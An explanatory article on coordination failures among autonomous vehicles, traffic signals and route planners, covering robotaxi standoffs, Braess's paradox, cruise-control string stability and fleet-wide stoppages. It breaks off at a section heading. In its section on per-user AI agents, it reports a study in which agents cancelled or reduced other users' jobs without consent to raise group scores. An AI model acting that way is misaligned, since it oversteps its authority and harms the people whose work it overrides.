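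On 27 December 2024, a Waymo robotaxi turning right in West Hollywood hit a Serve Robotics sidewalk delivery robot. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) describes a video in which the robot reached the kerb, backed up a little to correct its path and moved towards the ramp just as the Waymo came round the corner. Waymo told TechCrunch that its car had recognised the robot as an inanimate object and braked hard before hitting it at 4 miles per hour.

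The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2025), published a crash report from Waymo that almost certainly concerns the same collision. It does not name Serve or give the day, but the month, city, manoeuvre and speed match. According to the report, the Waymo had a green light and the robot was crossing against a steady "do not cross" signal. The robot stopped in the road, the Waymo began its turn, and the robot then set off again. Nobody was hurt. TechCrunch reported that the machines stayed locked together for about a minute and that there was no damage, but Waymo's report lists damage to both.

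The sequence resembles a failed round at the narrow gap, since one machine paused, the other went ahead, and then both were moving. However, Serve confirmed that a remote supervisor was controlling the robot, as was the company's practice at intersections, so the two systems were not both fully autonomous. Serve said that none of its robots had collided with a robotaxi before. Both companies said they had been in touch with each other to avoid another collision.

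### Rival robotaxis in Austin

Several encounters between competing fleets became public in 2026, all in Austin and none with a reported collision. In February, a passenger posted a video in which a Waymo turned onto a road and appeared to cross the yellow centre lines, and a Tesla robotaxi took evasive action (Benzinga, *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo As Autonomous Rivals Cross Paths*, 2026).

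In October, pedestrians filmed a standoff between a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a vehicle from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. Herger's *First Robotaxi Triell* (2026) calls it the first three-way standoff on film, after earlier "duels". The person filming said that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried to reverse out of the way, and that repeated moves back and forth did not resolve the standoff, according to *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技. A video cannot show what each car's software was planning or whether remote assistance staff were involved.

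A passenger's photographs from early November show a Cybercab between two Waymos. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reports the passenger's explanation that one Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab while another came up behind. The Cybercab had no room to give way, so either the Waymo in front had to reverse or the one behind had to make space.

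The lack of reported collisions between rival fleets is weak evidence that none happened, because minor crashes can get little attention. For example, EVwire's *Video: Waymo crashes into a Waymo in a Phoenix parking lot* said that hardly any news outlets had covered that collision between two cars from the same fleet.

### Turning a small difference into a decision

In August 2026, Qi and colleagues proposed a method for two cars to decide which goes first without radio messages or a fixed priority. Each car keeps a number, called its opinion, which starts near zero. When two cars merge, for example, a positive opinion commits a car to going first and a negative one to following. Each car also estimates the other car's opinion from how that car moves.

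If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the two opinions and a prime marks the rate of change, the simplest version is:

*z*₁′ = −*d z*₁ + *ρ* tanh(*κ*(*z*₁ − *z*₂))

*z*₂′ = −*d z*₂ + *ρ* tanh(*κ*(*z*₂ − *z*₁))

The first term pulls each opinion back towards zero. The second pushes it away from the other car's opinion, and the tanh function limits this push. The constant *ρ*, called attention, sets how strong the push is, and *κ* sets how sensitive it is to small differences.

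Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *x*′ = −*d x* + 2*ρ* tanh(*κx*), where *x* = *z*₁ − *z*₂ is the difference between the two cars' opinions. When *x* is small, tanh(*κx*) is close to *κx*, so *x*′ is approximately (2*ρκ* − *d*)*x*. If *ρ* is below *d*/(2*κ*), the difference fades and the cars remain undecided, but above that threshold it grows exponentially. In the paper's worked example all three constants are 3, so a small difference grows tenfold about every 0.15 units of time. The opinions settle near 1 and −1, and the cars take opposite roles.

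An exact tie would last forever, because *x* = 0 gives *x*′ = 0. The method therefore needs some asymmetry, but a tiny one is enough, and sensor noise will normally supply it. In this it resembles a coin toss, with the advantage that each car responds to what it can see the other doing. A car can also start with a preference for one role.

Qi and colleagues proved that a car using the method coordinates with any "rational" partner, meaning one willing to play its part in at least one acceptable outcome. The partner may run the same program, a different one, or a plan it never changes. The proof requires both cars to have the same list of acceptable outcomes and enough time for their opinions to settle before the cars act. If the cars do not communicate, the proof also requires each to estimate the other's opinion accurately enough.

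All the tests were simulations. In the narrow corridor, Qi and colleagues compared the method with the "nearer car first" rule and with cars committed in advance to one outcome (either the blue car or the red car pulls aside). The table shows what percentage of 100 runs succeeded.

| Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2: blue yields | Vehicle 2: red yields | Vehicle 2: nearer car first | Vehicle 2: opinion-guided |
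|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue yields | 100 | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| Red yields | 0 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Nearer car first | 48 | 51 | 76 | 100 |
| Opinion-guided | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With no failures in 100 runs, the actual failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would be far too high for a large fleet. The simulated cars were also given each other's destinations, which real cars usually don't have. In a separate test, two robot arms sharing a table completed their task in all 20 trials with the method. They completed it in 11 of 20 when one arm always had priority, partly because the other kept waiting whenever the first was delayed.

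A car that adapts to any committed partner will also give way to a stubborn one, so a company could take advantage by programming its cars never to yield. If two companies did this, encounters between their cars would again produce the 0% results in the table. The proof does not cover the San Francisco standoff, because a car that has stopped after a collision and will not move is not "rational" in the paper's sense.

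The proof also covers only two vehicles choosing between two options. Ten simulated vehicles crossed a cramped street layout without collision or deadlock, but Qi and colleagues assumed that each would meet at most one other at a time. When three or more vehicles meet, the equations no longer guarantee that they will take compatible roles, which leaves circular waiting and the three-way standoff in Austin unsolved.

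## Signals and route planners that work against each other

Two cars stuck nose to nose at a gap would both benefit from clearing the blockage. Route planners and traffic signals can have conflicting goals, which can delay drivers far more on a larger scale, even while every car keeps moving. A route planner looks for the quickest trip for one user, while a signal controller reduces delay for the traffic its detectors count. Neither accounts for the delay that one driver's choice causes other drivers, and each reacts to what the other has just done.

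### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every trip take longer. In a common example, 4,000 drivers travel from a start point to an end point through either A or B.

| Stretch of road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Start to A | Number of drivers on it ÷ 100 |
| A to end | 45 |
| Start to B | 45 |
| B to end | Number of drivers on it ÷ 100 |

The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to use it gets through in about 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, so others follow and fill the two stretches that slow down with traffic. When all 4,000 drivers use the link, each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A single driver who went back to an old route would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody switches. In this equilibrium, every trip takes 15 minutes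 longer than before the link opened.

Route planners push traffic towards this kind of equilibrium by telling drivers about quicker alternatives they would otherwise have missed. If travel times rise linearly with traffic, as they do here, the total time at equilibrium is at most a third above the lowest possible total, according to a proof cited in *Intelligent Control of Urban Road Networks* (Smith, 2009). Waiting times at a traffic light rise much more steeply as the junction approaches its capacity, so this limit does not apply there.

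### A short narrow road and a long wide one

Suppose two roads lead from the same place to the same traffic light. The short road can carry 1,000 vehicles an hour if its light is always green. The long road is twice as wide and can carry 2,000, but it takes a minute longer to drive. Demand is 1,500 vehicles an hour.

If *x* vehicles an hour take the short road, they need a green light for *x*/1,000 of the time, and the others need one for (1,500 − *x*)/2,000 of the time. The two shares add up to 0.75 + *x*/2,000, which reaches 1 when *x* is 500. If more than 500 take the short road, no signal timing can serve everyone, and queues grow as long as the demand lasts.

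Webster's method, a standard way to time signals, makes both roads equally saturated. A road's saturation *S* is the traffic that arrives divided by the traffic its green time can carry, and here it is 0.75 + *x*/2,000 on both roads. As a simplification, let the average wait be 10*S*/(1 − *S*) seconds, which is short when there is spare capacity and grows without limit as *S* approaches 1. The two roads then have equal waits, so the short road is always a minute quicker, and drivers keep moving to it until the junction saturates.

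Smith (1979) first showed in *Traffic control and route-choice; a simple example* that Webster's method can severely reduce a network's capacity in this way. Smith later developed a different rule, P0, which sets the green times so that capacity multiplied by delay is the same on both roads. The wide road has twice the capacity of the short road, so drivers on the short road must wait twice as long. The table gives the wait in seconds, plus the extra minute for the long road.

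| Vehicles per hour on the short road | Webster: short road | Webster: long road | P0: short road | P0: long road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 100 | 75 | 97.5 |
| 250 | 70 | 130 | 120 | 120 |
| 400 | 190 | 250 | 300 | 210 |

Under P0, if 400 vehicles an hour take the short road, it is 90 seconds slower than the long one, so drivers switch back. If only 100 take it, it is quicker than the long one, and more drivers switch to it. Traffic on the short road settles at 250 vehicles an hour, well below saturation. With this formula, the average wait over all drivers is the same under both rules for any given split of traffic, so P0 changes only how the waiting is divided among them.

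A controller that minimises delay can fail in the same way as Webster's method. In Smith's 2009 version, the short, narrow road has more traffic and longer waits, so the controller gives it more green time. That attracts more drivers, and the cycle repeats until the road has all the traffic and green time. Switching to P0 doubles the capacity of this small network. The feedback can also empty one of two identical roads. When Smith analysed that case under equal saturation, an even split was stable at low demand, but above a threshold a small excess on one road grew until that road carried all the traffic.

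Tests of P0 on realistic networks have had mixed results. The thesis *Integrated Anticipatory Control of Road Networks* reviews a simulation of a British network in which Webster's method gave the least delay in light congestion and P0 gave the least in heavy congestion. It also reviews a study by Van Vuren and Van Vliet (1992), in which plain delay minimisation did best.

P0 can also leave too much traffic on the long road after the rush hour. Satsukawa, Iryo and colleagues analysed two roads with the same 1:2 ratio of capacities in *Adjustment process of decentralised signal control policies with route choices* (2025). Near saturation, P0 made full use of the junction. At moderate demand, traffic could settle into one of several equilibria, depending on whether demand was rising or falling. As demand fell from its peak, many drivers stayed on the long road because it still had most of the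 green time, and P0 kept giving it that time because they were there. Total travel time was higher than at the same demand before the peak.

### Reacting and anticipating

Traffic engineers often account for rerouting by alternating between two steps. They optimise the signals for current traffic, then work out how drivers will respond, and repeat until nothing changes. Dickson (1981), in *A note on traffic assignment and signal timings*, used a simple example to show that this procedure can make the network perform worse. *Integrated Anticipatory Control of Road Networks* criticises Dickson's travel-time formula as not very realistic, but also cites Wong and colleagues (1999), who used established traffic and signal software and found that alternating increased total travel time by 7%. When they instead searched for the best signal timings with the drivers' response included, total travel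 time fell by 4%. In another set of 3,520 simulations, however, alternating was the best method in most of the realistic cases.

Alternatively, the signal controller can anticipate how drivers will respond. Game theorists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game, in which the leader commits to a choice knowing how the followers will react. *The myth of traffic-responsive signal control* (Evers and Proost, 2015) compares a controller that leads with one that follows, using two roads, only one of which slows down as traffic increases.

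For example, suppose the first road takes 300 seconds when empty and 310 with everyone on it, the second always takes 320, and the signal has a 60-second cycle. A responsive controller gives each road green time in proportion to its traffic. If everyone is on the second road, the first gets almost no green time. A driver who tries the first road waits 30 seconds on average and takes 330 seconds in total, so everyone stays on the second road, which takes 320. A controller that anticipates the drivers' response gives the first road the green light, so drivers switch to it and every trip takes 310 seconds.

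In this model, a signal controller that anticipates how drivers will respond can never do worse than one that reacts to them, because it could always choose the timings that the reactive controller would have ended up with. That depends on predicting the drivers correctly. Evers and Proost assumed a fixed, known demand, and they point out that responsive signals might compare better when demand varies. The drivers' response now also depends on route planners, and an app company can change its algorithm without telling the city.

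### Giving everyone the same advice

Route planners can cause trouble even without a signal. For example, 1,000 drivers might choose between two equally good roads in every five-minute period. If a trip takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 drivers on the road, an even split gives 15 minutes. An app whose estimates lag by one period sends all its users to the road that was quicker last time. That road becomes the slower one, so in the next period the app sends its users to the other.

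If a share *u* of drivers follow the app and the rest split evenly, the average trip takes 15 + 5*u*² minutes. The average is 15.2 minutes when one driver in five uses the app, and 20 when everyone does. App users are always on the busier road, so they have longer trips than drivers who ignore the app. Real apps update more smoothly than this, but Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks*, note that studies have found that live guidance can cause both congestion and oscillation. They derived a class of traffic information that keeps a model network stable and free-flowing, and aimed to do so without making the information less credible to drivers.

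One remedy is to give different advice to different drivers. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested a similar idea with language models. Groups of nine agents saw the same record and chose between shared resources, and each group could complete up to eight jobs. When each agent also received a different number, the groups averaged 7.25 jobs with two of the models, Sol and Gemini. When all nine agents received the same number, they averaged 5.12 and 5.50. Across groups, the total number of agents choosing each resource hardly changed, so the improvement came from spreading agents out within each group. The different numbers did not help with Haiku, whose agents all chose the same resource regardless.

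In an experiment in 10 large US cities, published in *Nature Cities*, Google Research spread drivers out by changing the Maps algorithm to prefer alternative routes with similar travel times and similar kinds of road. Redirecting a small fraction of trips measurably improved driving speeds and reduced emissions across each city. This is the best evidence that a route planner can help people who do not use it. The alternative routes took users about as long, but bigger gains might require sending some users on slower ones.

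Google also advises cities on signal timing through Green Light, a scheme that uses driving patterns from Maps. According to *Google AI reduces stop-and-go city traffic* (Payne, 2025), Green Light covered more than 70 intersections in May 2025 and had the potential to reduce stops by up to 30%. Counting stops at one junction would not show whether the smoother flow had attracted drivers from other streets, the effect Smith and Dickson warned about.

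### Cars that go round in circles

Rerouting can also fail if a car keeps no record of where it has been. Saifullah and Palmer (2025), in *Multi-Agent Coordination in Autonomous Vehicle Routing*, simulated 15 to 55 vehicles on a network of 86 junctions, some of which were temporarily blocked. A car that reached a blocked junction turned back and took the shortest remaining route. If it then reached a second blocked junction, its new shortest route often led back to the first.

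| Behaviour at a blocked junction | Average trip, seconds | Route recalculations per car |
|---|---|---|
| No blocked junctions | 19 | 0 |
| Wait for it to clear | 36 | 0 |
| Reroute without memory | 105 | 9.8 |
| Reroute with a shared memory of blockages | 33 | 1.7 |

In the worst scenario that Saifullah and Palmer describe in detail, with 55 cars and 20 blockages, the average trip took 186 seconds without memory, compared with 24 seconds on clear roads. They conclude that shared memory is essential, but their figures support a weaker claim, since cars that waited took only 11% longer than cars with memory. The set-up also favoured waiting. Blockages lasted 10 seconds and cars rerouted after 8, so a detour could save at most two seconds of waiting. Travel times on each road were constant, so the simulation did not include congestion. It demonstrates a programming error that developers should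 avoid, but it gives little evidence of how often real fleets would go round in circles.

### One agent for each user or one for all

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured what is lost when each user has a separate AI agent planning for them. The study placed agents in 77 scenarios where users' requests competed for something scarce. In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers needed to get their changes into a shared program before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The study compared a single coordinator that served everyone with a team of agents, one for each user, that could message each other.

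The table gives results for two Anthropic models as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Shared resource | Opus 5: team | Opus 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Queue for program changes | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic appointments | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |

In the computing scenarios, teams whose agents could not communicate did far worse still, at 7% and 2%. Larger teams were less active, and for Sonnet 5 the share of agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10% as the number of agents rose from 4 to 16. In a fourth set of scenarios, with group orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request almost always reached the agent responsible for the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent placed the order without having read it.

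Agents also did better when they had shared priorities or stricter instructions. In the program queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priority did about as well without a leader as with one (97%). In the clinic, stricter instructions raised the Opus 5 teams to 95%, well above their score with a coordinator. Much of the loss therefore came from a lack of agreed priorities and procedures. A city could set these without planning every trip itself.

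A high score for the group can hide harm to individuals. Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or reduced other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher. Another language model judged whether there was consent, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's. The agents worked through text and software tools, so the figures cannot be applied to traffic.

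### Charging for the road

Economists usually propose charging drivers for the delay they cause others. In the Braess example, a charge equal to the value of 25 minutes of a driver's time would keep everyone off the new link, so nobody would pay it. All trips would take 65 minutes again.

A slightly lower charge, worth 22.5 minutes, gives the lowest average travel time, 64.7 minutes. About 500 drivers then pay for a 45-minute trip, while the other 3,500 take 67.5 minutes, which is slower than if the link had never opened. If some drivers are richer than others, they will tend to take the fast trips because the charge matters less to them. The charge alone doesn't compensate the slower drivers, but the city can use the revenue to do so.

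Charges for entering a city centre have a good record of reducing traffic. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026), a study of New York's 2025 charge, reports that traffic fell by about 20% during Stockholm's 2006 trial and stayed lower after the charge became permanent, and that London and Milan had similar reductions. However, a boundary charge affects how many cars enter, and drivers and their route planners still choose which streets to use inside. Prices for individual streets could influence that choice, but the operator would need to know where each car had been, while a boundary charge requires only a record of which cars entered.

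Driverless cars could also weigh the delay they would impose on others when deciding whether to yield, without any money changing hands. Researchers at the University of Sydney are studying this idea, called "micro pricing". A driverless van with non-urgent freight might give way to a pedestrian, who might in turn give way to a full driverless bus. The researchers say that who gets priority is ultimately a political decision. Auctions for the right to cross a junction, discussed later with junction managers, would make that decision depend more on what users are willing to pay.

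### Who sets the common goal

Cooperative routing uses one system to spread traffic without charges. In a simulation of New York, *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) found less congestion in the busiest areas than when each car took its own shortest path. In practice, such a system would need to know where most cars were going, including those guided by competing apps and those in competing robotaxi fleets. Users would have to trust it with data about their movements, and companies would have to share data that reveals where their customers are. An app that sent some users on slower routes could also lose them to one that did not.

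People who live along the alternative routes may also object. *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) describes how apps repeatedly sent drivers from congested highways through the narrow streets of Leonia, New Jersey, in 2017. According to City Monitor, residents elsewhere in the United States kept through traffic away by reporting fake accidents on their streets to Waze. A cooperative planner that minimised total travel time could still send cars down those streets, because it considers only drivers' travel time. A town that wants to protect the streets has to make that part of the planner's goal or close them with bollards.

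Public authorities can also disagree about the goal. A ring road and the city streets beside it often belong to different agencies, and either agency can relieve its own roads by pushing traffic onto the other's. *Urban networks with ring roads* treats this as a three-player game between the two authorities and the drivers. *Integrated Anticipatory Control of Road Networks* reports that, in simulations of such a case, delays were lower when the authorities anticipated the drivers' response than when they kept reacting to current traffic, even if each authority planned separately.

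## Small speed changes that grow along a line of vehicles

A car can delay those behind it even in a single lane, where there are no routes to choose. When one driver brakes briefly, the next often brakes a little harder, and so on until traffic farther back stops for no visible reason. Engineers call this a phantom jam or a stop-and-go wave. Automatic car-following can amplify these waves or almost remove them, depending on how its designers tune it.

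### How a car follows the one ahead

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds the speed the driver has chosen until the car catches up with another, and then keeps its distance. Radar measures the gap and the relative speed, and after a processing delay the controller accelerates or brakes. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, approximated commercial systems with this rule for the car's acceleration *a*:

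*a*(*t*) = *k*₁[*s*(*t* − *τ*) − *s*₀ − *T v*(*t*)] + *k*₂[*u*(*t* − *τ*) − *v*(*t*)]

Here *s* is the gap, *u* is the speed of the car ahead, *v* is the car's own speed and *τ* is the delay. The car aims for a gap of *s*₀ metres plus *T* seconds of travel. The constant *k*₁ sets how strongly the car corrects a wrong gap, and *k*₂ sets how strongly it corrects a difference in speed.

### String stability

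A line of cars is string stable if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one car to the next. When the car ahead speeds up and slows down in a regular wave, the gain is the size of the follower's speed variation divided by that of the car ahead. The gain depends on the wave's frequency, and a real dip in speed is a mixture of frequencies, so string stability requires a gain of at most 1 at every frequency.

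With a gain of 1.2 per car, a dip of 2 km/h grows to 2 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 12.4 km/h by the tenth car behind. In traffic moving at 50 km/h, the eighteenth car would have to stop. With a gain of 0.9, the dip fades to 0.7 km/h by the tenth car.

Delay and short gaps raise the gain because they can leave the follower too close when the car ahead slows. Suppose the car ahead slows by 2 metres per second and the follower does the same 1.5 seconds later. The gap shrinks by 3 metres in the meantime. If *T* is 1 second, the follower's target gap shrinks by only 2 metres, so it is a metre too close and has to drop back by driving more slowly than the car ahead, which amplifies the original slowdown. If *T* is 2 seconds, the target gap shrinks by 4 metres and the follower doesn't need to slow further.

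Without any delay, the gain *G* at angular frequency *ω* follows from the rule above:

*G*² = (*k*₁² + *k*₂²*ω*²) / [(*k*₁ − *ω*²)² + (*k*₂ + *k*₁*T*)²*ω*²]

The gain stays at or below 1 at every frequency only if *k*₁*T*² + 2*k*₂*T* is at least 2. Delay makes the requirement stricter. The table shows the highest gain at any frequency for a full-size sedan that Gunter and colleagues tested, using their fitted values of 0.052 for *k*₁ and 0.338 for *k*₂. The car's actual settings were close to those in the first row with the delay included.

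| Time gap *T* | Highest gain, no delay | Highest gain, 0.95-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 seconds | 1.13 | 1.28 |
| 2 seconds | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| 3.5 seconds | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This car would therefore need a gap of about 3.5 seconds to stop amplifying disturbances. At 100 km/h that is nearly 100 metres, and other drivers would keep moving into it.

### Road tests of adaptive cruise control

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. Each car followed a lead car through a set pattern of speed changes while GPS receivers recorded both. They then fitted the rule above to each model at its shortest and longest gap settings. All 14 combinations were string unstable. Even without the delay, *k*₁*T*² + 2*k*₂*T* comes to between 0.30 and 0.89 for these cars, far below the required 2. The cars responded too weakly for the gaps they kept,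 so faster sensors alone would not have made them stable.

The researchers checked the result with seven identical sedans following a lead car at 50 miles per hour. The lead car slowed by 6 miles per hour, and each follower slowed more than the one before it. The seventh slowed by 25, which took it below the system's minimum speed and returned control to the driver. On average, each car slowed about 1.23 times as much as the one ahead. The fitted model had predicted that the last car would slow by only 21 miles per hour.

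*Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) also found a luxury electric sedan string unstable and cites similar findings from 2003 and 2014. In December 2019, AA4CC, a research group at the Czech Technical University, found string instability in a line of cars that private owners had volunteered. These tests do not show that ACC is worse than human driving, which also produces waves. Gunter and colleagues left that comparison to later work.

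### Whether newer cars do better

Later evidence is mixed. In November 2023, researchers from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre drove three recent driver-assistance cars about 3,000 km in Germany. One of them could not hold a steady speed even behind a car that did. *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication* (Donà, Mattas and colleagues, 2024) reports that this car's speed swung about 0.9 metres per second above and below the average every 27 seconds, and that the car behind it did not damp the swings. In a simulation with such a car in front of 19 others, typical acceleration and braking more than doubled, but traffic flow fell by only 1.5%.

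Another production car used only radar to react to both the vehicle directly in front and the one ahead of it. According to *Experimental investigation of the multianticipation mechanism* (2024), this improved string stability by only about 10% but doubled the shortest time to a possible collision.

Electric cars may follow more smoothly, because their motors respond faster and they can slow down by regenerative braking. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (Geffen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten electric and ten combustion cars using ACC. The electric cars' speed typically differed from their cruising speed by 0.39 metres per second, compared with 0.66 for the combustion cars. However, this measure does not show whether a disturbance grows from car to car, and the unstable luxury sedan was also electric. The data also come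 from a collection published in 2021.

The most encouraging result comes from German tests in late 2023 of a system that takes over responsibility for driving in motorway jams. A car using it typically slowed 83% as much as the car ahead, at a gap of 1.6 seconds. With ordinary ACC and a slightly shorter gap, the same car slowed 131% as much. A system can therefore be string stable at an ordinary gap, at least at speeds up to 60 km/h. All these tests used cars on sale to the public, so they are not direct evidence about robotaxis.

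### One controlled car on a ring

A single well-tuned car can also remove a wave that human drivers have created. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) put 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track. They told the drivers to follow the car ahead and close any gap that opened. Waves appeared within three minutes in every experiment, although the track had no junctions, lane changes or obstacles.

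The researchers then had one car hold roughly the average speed of the traffic, letting a gap open when the car ahead sped up and close when that car slowed. It braked only when the gap became unsafe. In experiment A, software held a speed that an observer had chosen. In B, a trained driver did much the same without automation. In C, software estimated the average speed from the car's own recent driving. The table compares traffic during the wave with the best period of control.

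| Measure, all cars | A: software, chosen speed | B: human driver | C: software, own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of speed, m/s | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Fuel, litres per 100 km | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Hard braking, events per car per km | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Vehicles per hour | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

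The benefit depended on the controlled car's speed. In experiment A, 7.5 metres per second worked best. At 8 metres per second, the car was faster than the traffic and repeatedly had to slow down, and the wave came back. The wave also returned after the researchers switched the control off. The figures for the best periods probably overstate what continuous operation would achieve. Drivers on the ring also couldn't change lanes to fill the gap in front of the controlled car.

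### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

From 14 to 18 November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium of universities, working with Nissan and the state of Tennessee, tried the idea in rush-hour traffic near Nashville. Human drivers steered 100 cars with modified cruise control. These cars made up roughly 2% or more of local traffic, according to *CIRCLES*, the project's report to the US Department of Energy. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)*, published in 2025, explains that a central program suggested speeds to the cars over the mobile phone network. Software in each car then adjusted the car's speed using data from its sensors.

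The test itself could have caused a jam. Ameli, McQuade and colleagues (2024), in *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium*, calculated that if all 100 cars drove the same loop, they would add about 176 vehicles an hour to each traffic light where they turned round. At one exit, only 355 vehicles an hour were already turning left. The researchers expected a long queue, so they split the cars between two overlapping loops.

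*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest measurement in traffic, which covers one car and one wave. On 16 November, 276 roadside cameras tracked the vehicles around a controlled Toyota. The standard deviation of speed was 4.4 metres per second among cars up to 1,400 metres ahead of the Toyota and 3.1 among cars up to 400 metres behind it, so the variance (the square of the standard deviation) was 52% lower behind it. In a lane without a controlled car, the wave continued through the same stretch of road.

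| Cars behind, up to | Change in speed variance compared with cars up to 1,400 m ahead |
|---|---|
| 200 m | −58% |
| 600 m | −52% |
| 800 m | −41% |
| 1,000 m | −22% |
| 1,400 m | +5% |

The waves began to reappear about 600 metres behind the controlled car. If that is typical, smoothing a whole motorway would require one every few hundred metres in each lane. One wave is too little evidence to establish the distance, and the cars ahead of the controlled car may have differed from those behind it for other reasons.

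Evidence for the fleet as a whole is weaker. Ameli and colleagues wrote that preliminary analyses suggested a measurable effect on traffic, but their detailed traffic forecasts came from simulations before the test. A team member writing for INFORMS (2023), a professional society for operations research, also reported average energy savings of more than 15% in simulation and hoped the road test would reproduce them. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses more than 500,000 vehicle paths, based on recordings from the same motorway in 2024, to estimate what smoothing could save, but it does not measure the savings from controlled cars.

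### Why a car's own passengers may not notice

In the line of seven sedans, a gain of 1.23 would make the first follower slow by about 7.4 miles per hour when the lead car slowed by 6. Its passenger would hardly notice the difference. The passenger in the seventh car had a much rougher ride, but the first follower had no information about that and no instruction to prevent it. A short gap may also suit the first follower's passenger, because fewer drivers cut in, but it increases the disturbance for everyone behind.

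Goals conflict here as they do in route choice, where each driver ignores the delay they cause others. Every car in a long line would benefit if the cars ahead damped disturbances, but when a manufacturer tunes its cars to do so, much of the benefit goes to other companies' customers. The traffic that a car smooths on a motorway stays behind it, whereas the controlled car on the ring eventually met the traffic it had smoothed.

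*Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) proposes that cars linked by radio should respond to the traffic behind them as well as ahead. A car's controller could then detect when its braking was disrupting traffic further back and correct for it. The controller's designers would still have to decide how much speed or comfort the car's passengers should give up for the traffic behind.

### Sharing acceleration by radio

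Radar reveals that the car ahead is braking only once its speed has begun to change. A radio message can report the braking as it starts. Engineers call following with such messages cooperative adaptive cruise control. In a simple version, each car adds the acceleration of the car ahead to its own command. If the message arrives and takes effect without delay, the gain becomes:

*G*² = [(*k*₁ − *ω*²)² + *k*₂²*ω*²] / [(*k*₁ − *ω*²)² + (*k*₂ + *k*₁*T*)²*ω*²]

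The top and bottom differ only in the *k*₁*T* term, which makes the bottom larger, so the gain is below 1 for every wave, however short the time gap. Even the weak responses of the 2018 cars would keep it below 1.

Messages take time to arrive, and engines and brakes take time to respond, so cars still need a minimum gap. In simulations of radio-linked electric cars, *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) found that disturbances grew along the line at a gap of 0.2 seconds but not at gaps above about 0.4 seconds. Shorter gaps would also let more cars use the road. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review, cites an estimate that a lane could carry about 4,000 vehicles an hour, or one every 0.9 seconds, if every vehicle had radio-linked following. It reports that ordinary ACC makes no meaningful difference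 to capacity.

Gunter and colleagues noted in 2019 that radio-linked following had worked in experiments, even with human drivers in the line, but that no car on sale offered it. Five years later, *Experimental investigation of the multianticipation mechanism* still described the uptake of connected vehicles as struggling. The benefit grows slowly at first because a car can use the link only if the car in front has compatible equipment. If 10% of cars are equipped and they mix at random with the rest, only 1% of all cars are equipped and directly behind another equipped car. The other equipped cars have to rely on radar and keep a longer gap.

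## Many vehicles stopping at once

Driverless cars can stop all over a city within a short time because they run the same software, depend on the same network or wait for help from the same small group of people. Unlike in a stop-and-go wave, where each car disturbs the one behind it, the cars don't have to disturb one another for this to happen. Stopping to ask for help is a sensible precaution for one car in an unfamiliar situation, but when hundreds of cars do it at once, they block streets and overwhelm the people who are supposed to help them.

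### Independent and shared failures

Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and each needs help 1% of the time. If the cars need help independently of one another, about 8 need it at any moment and the number hardly ever exceeds 20, so 20 assistants are enough. Now suppose the cars need help only when something like a power cut affects all of them, which also happens 1% of the time. On average, 8 cars still need help, but the number at any moment is either 0 or 800, and 20 assistants cannot handle 800 requests at once.

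Each car's record looks the same in both cases, so per-mile safety statistics and tests of individual cars reveal little about this risk.

### The San Francisco blackout

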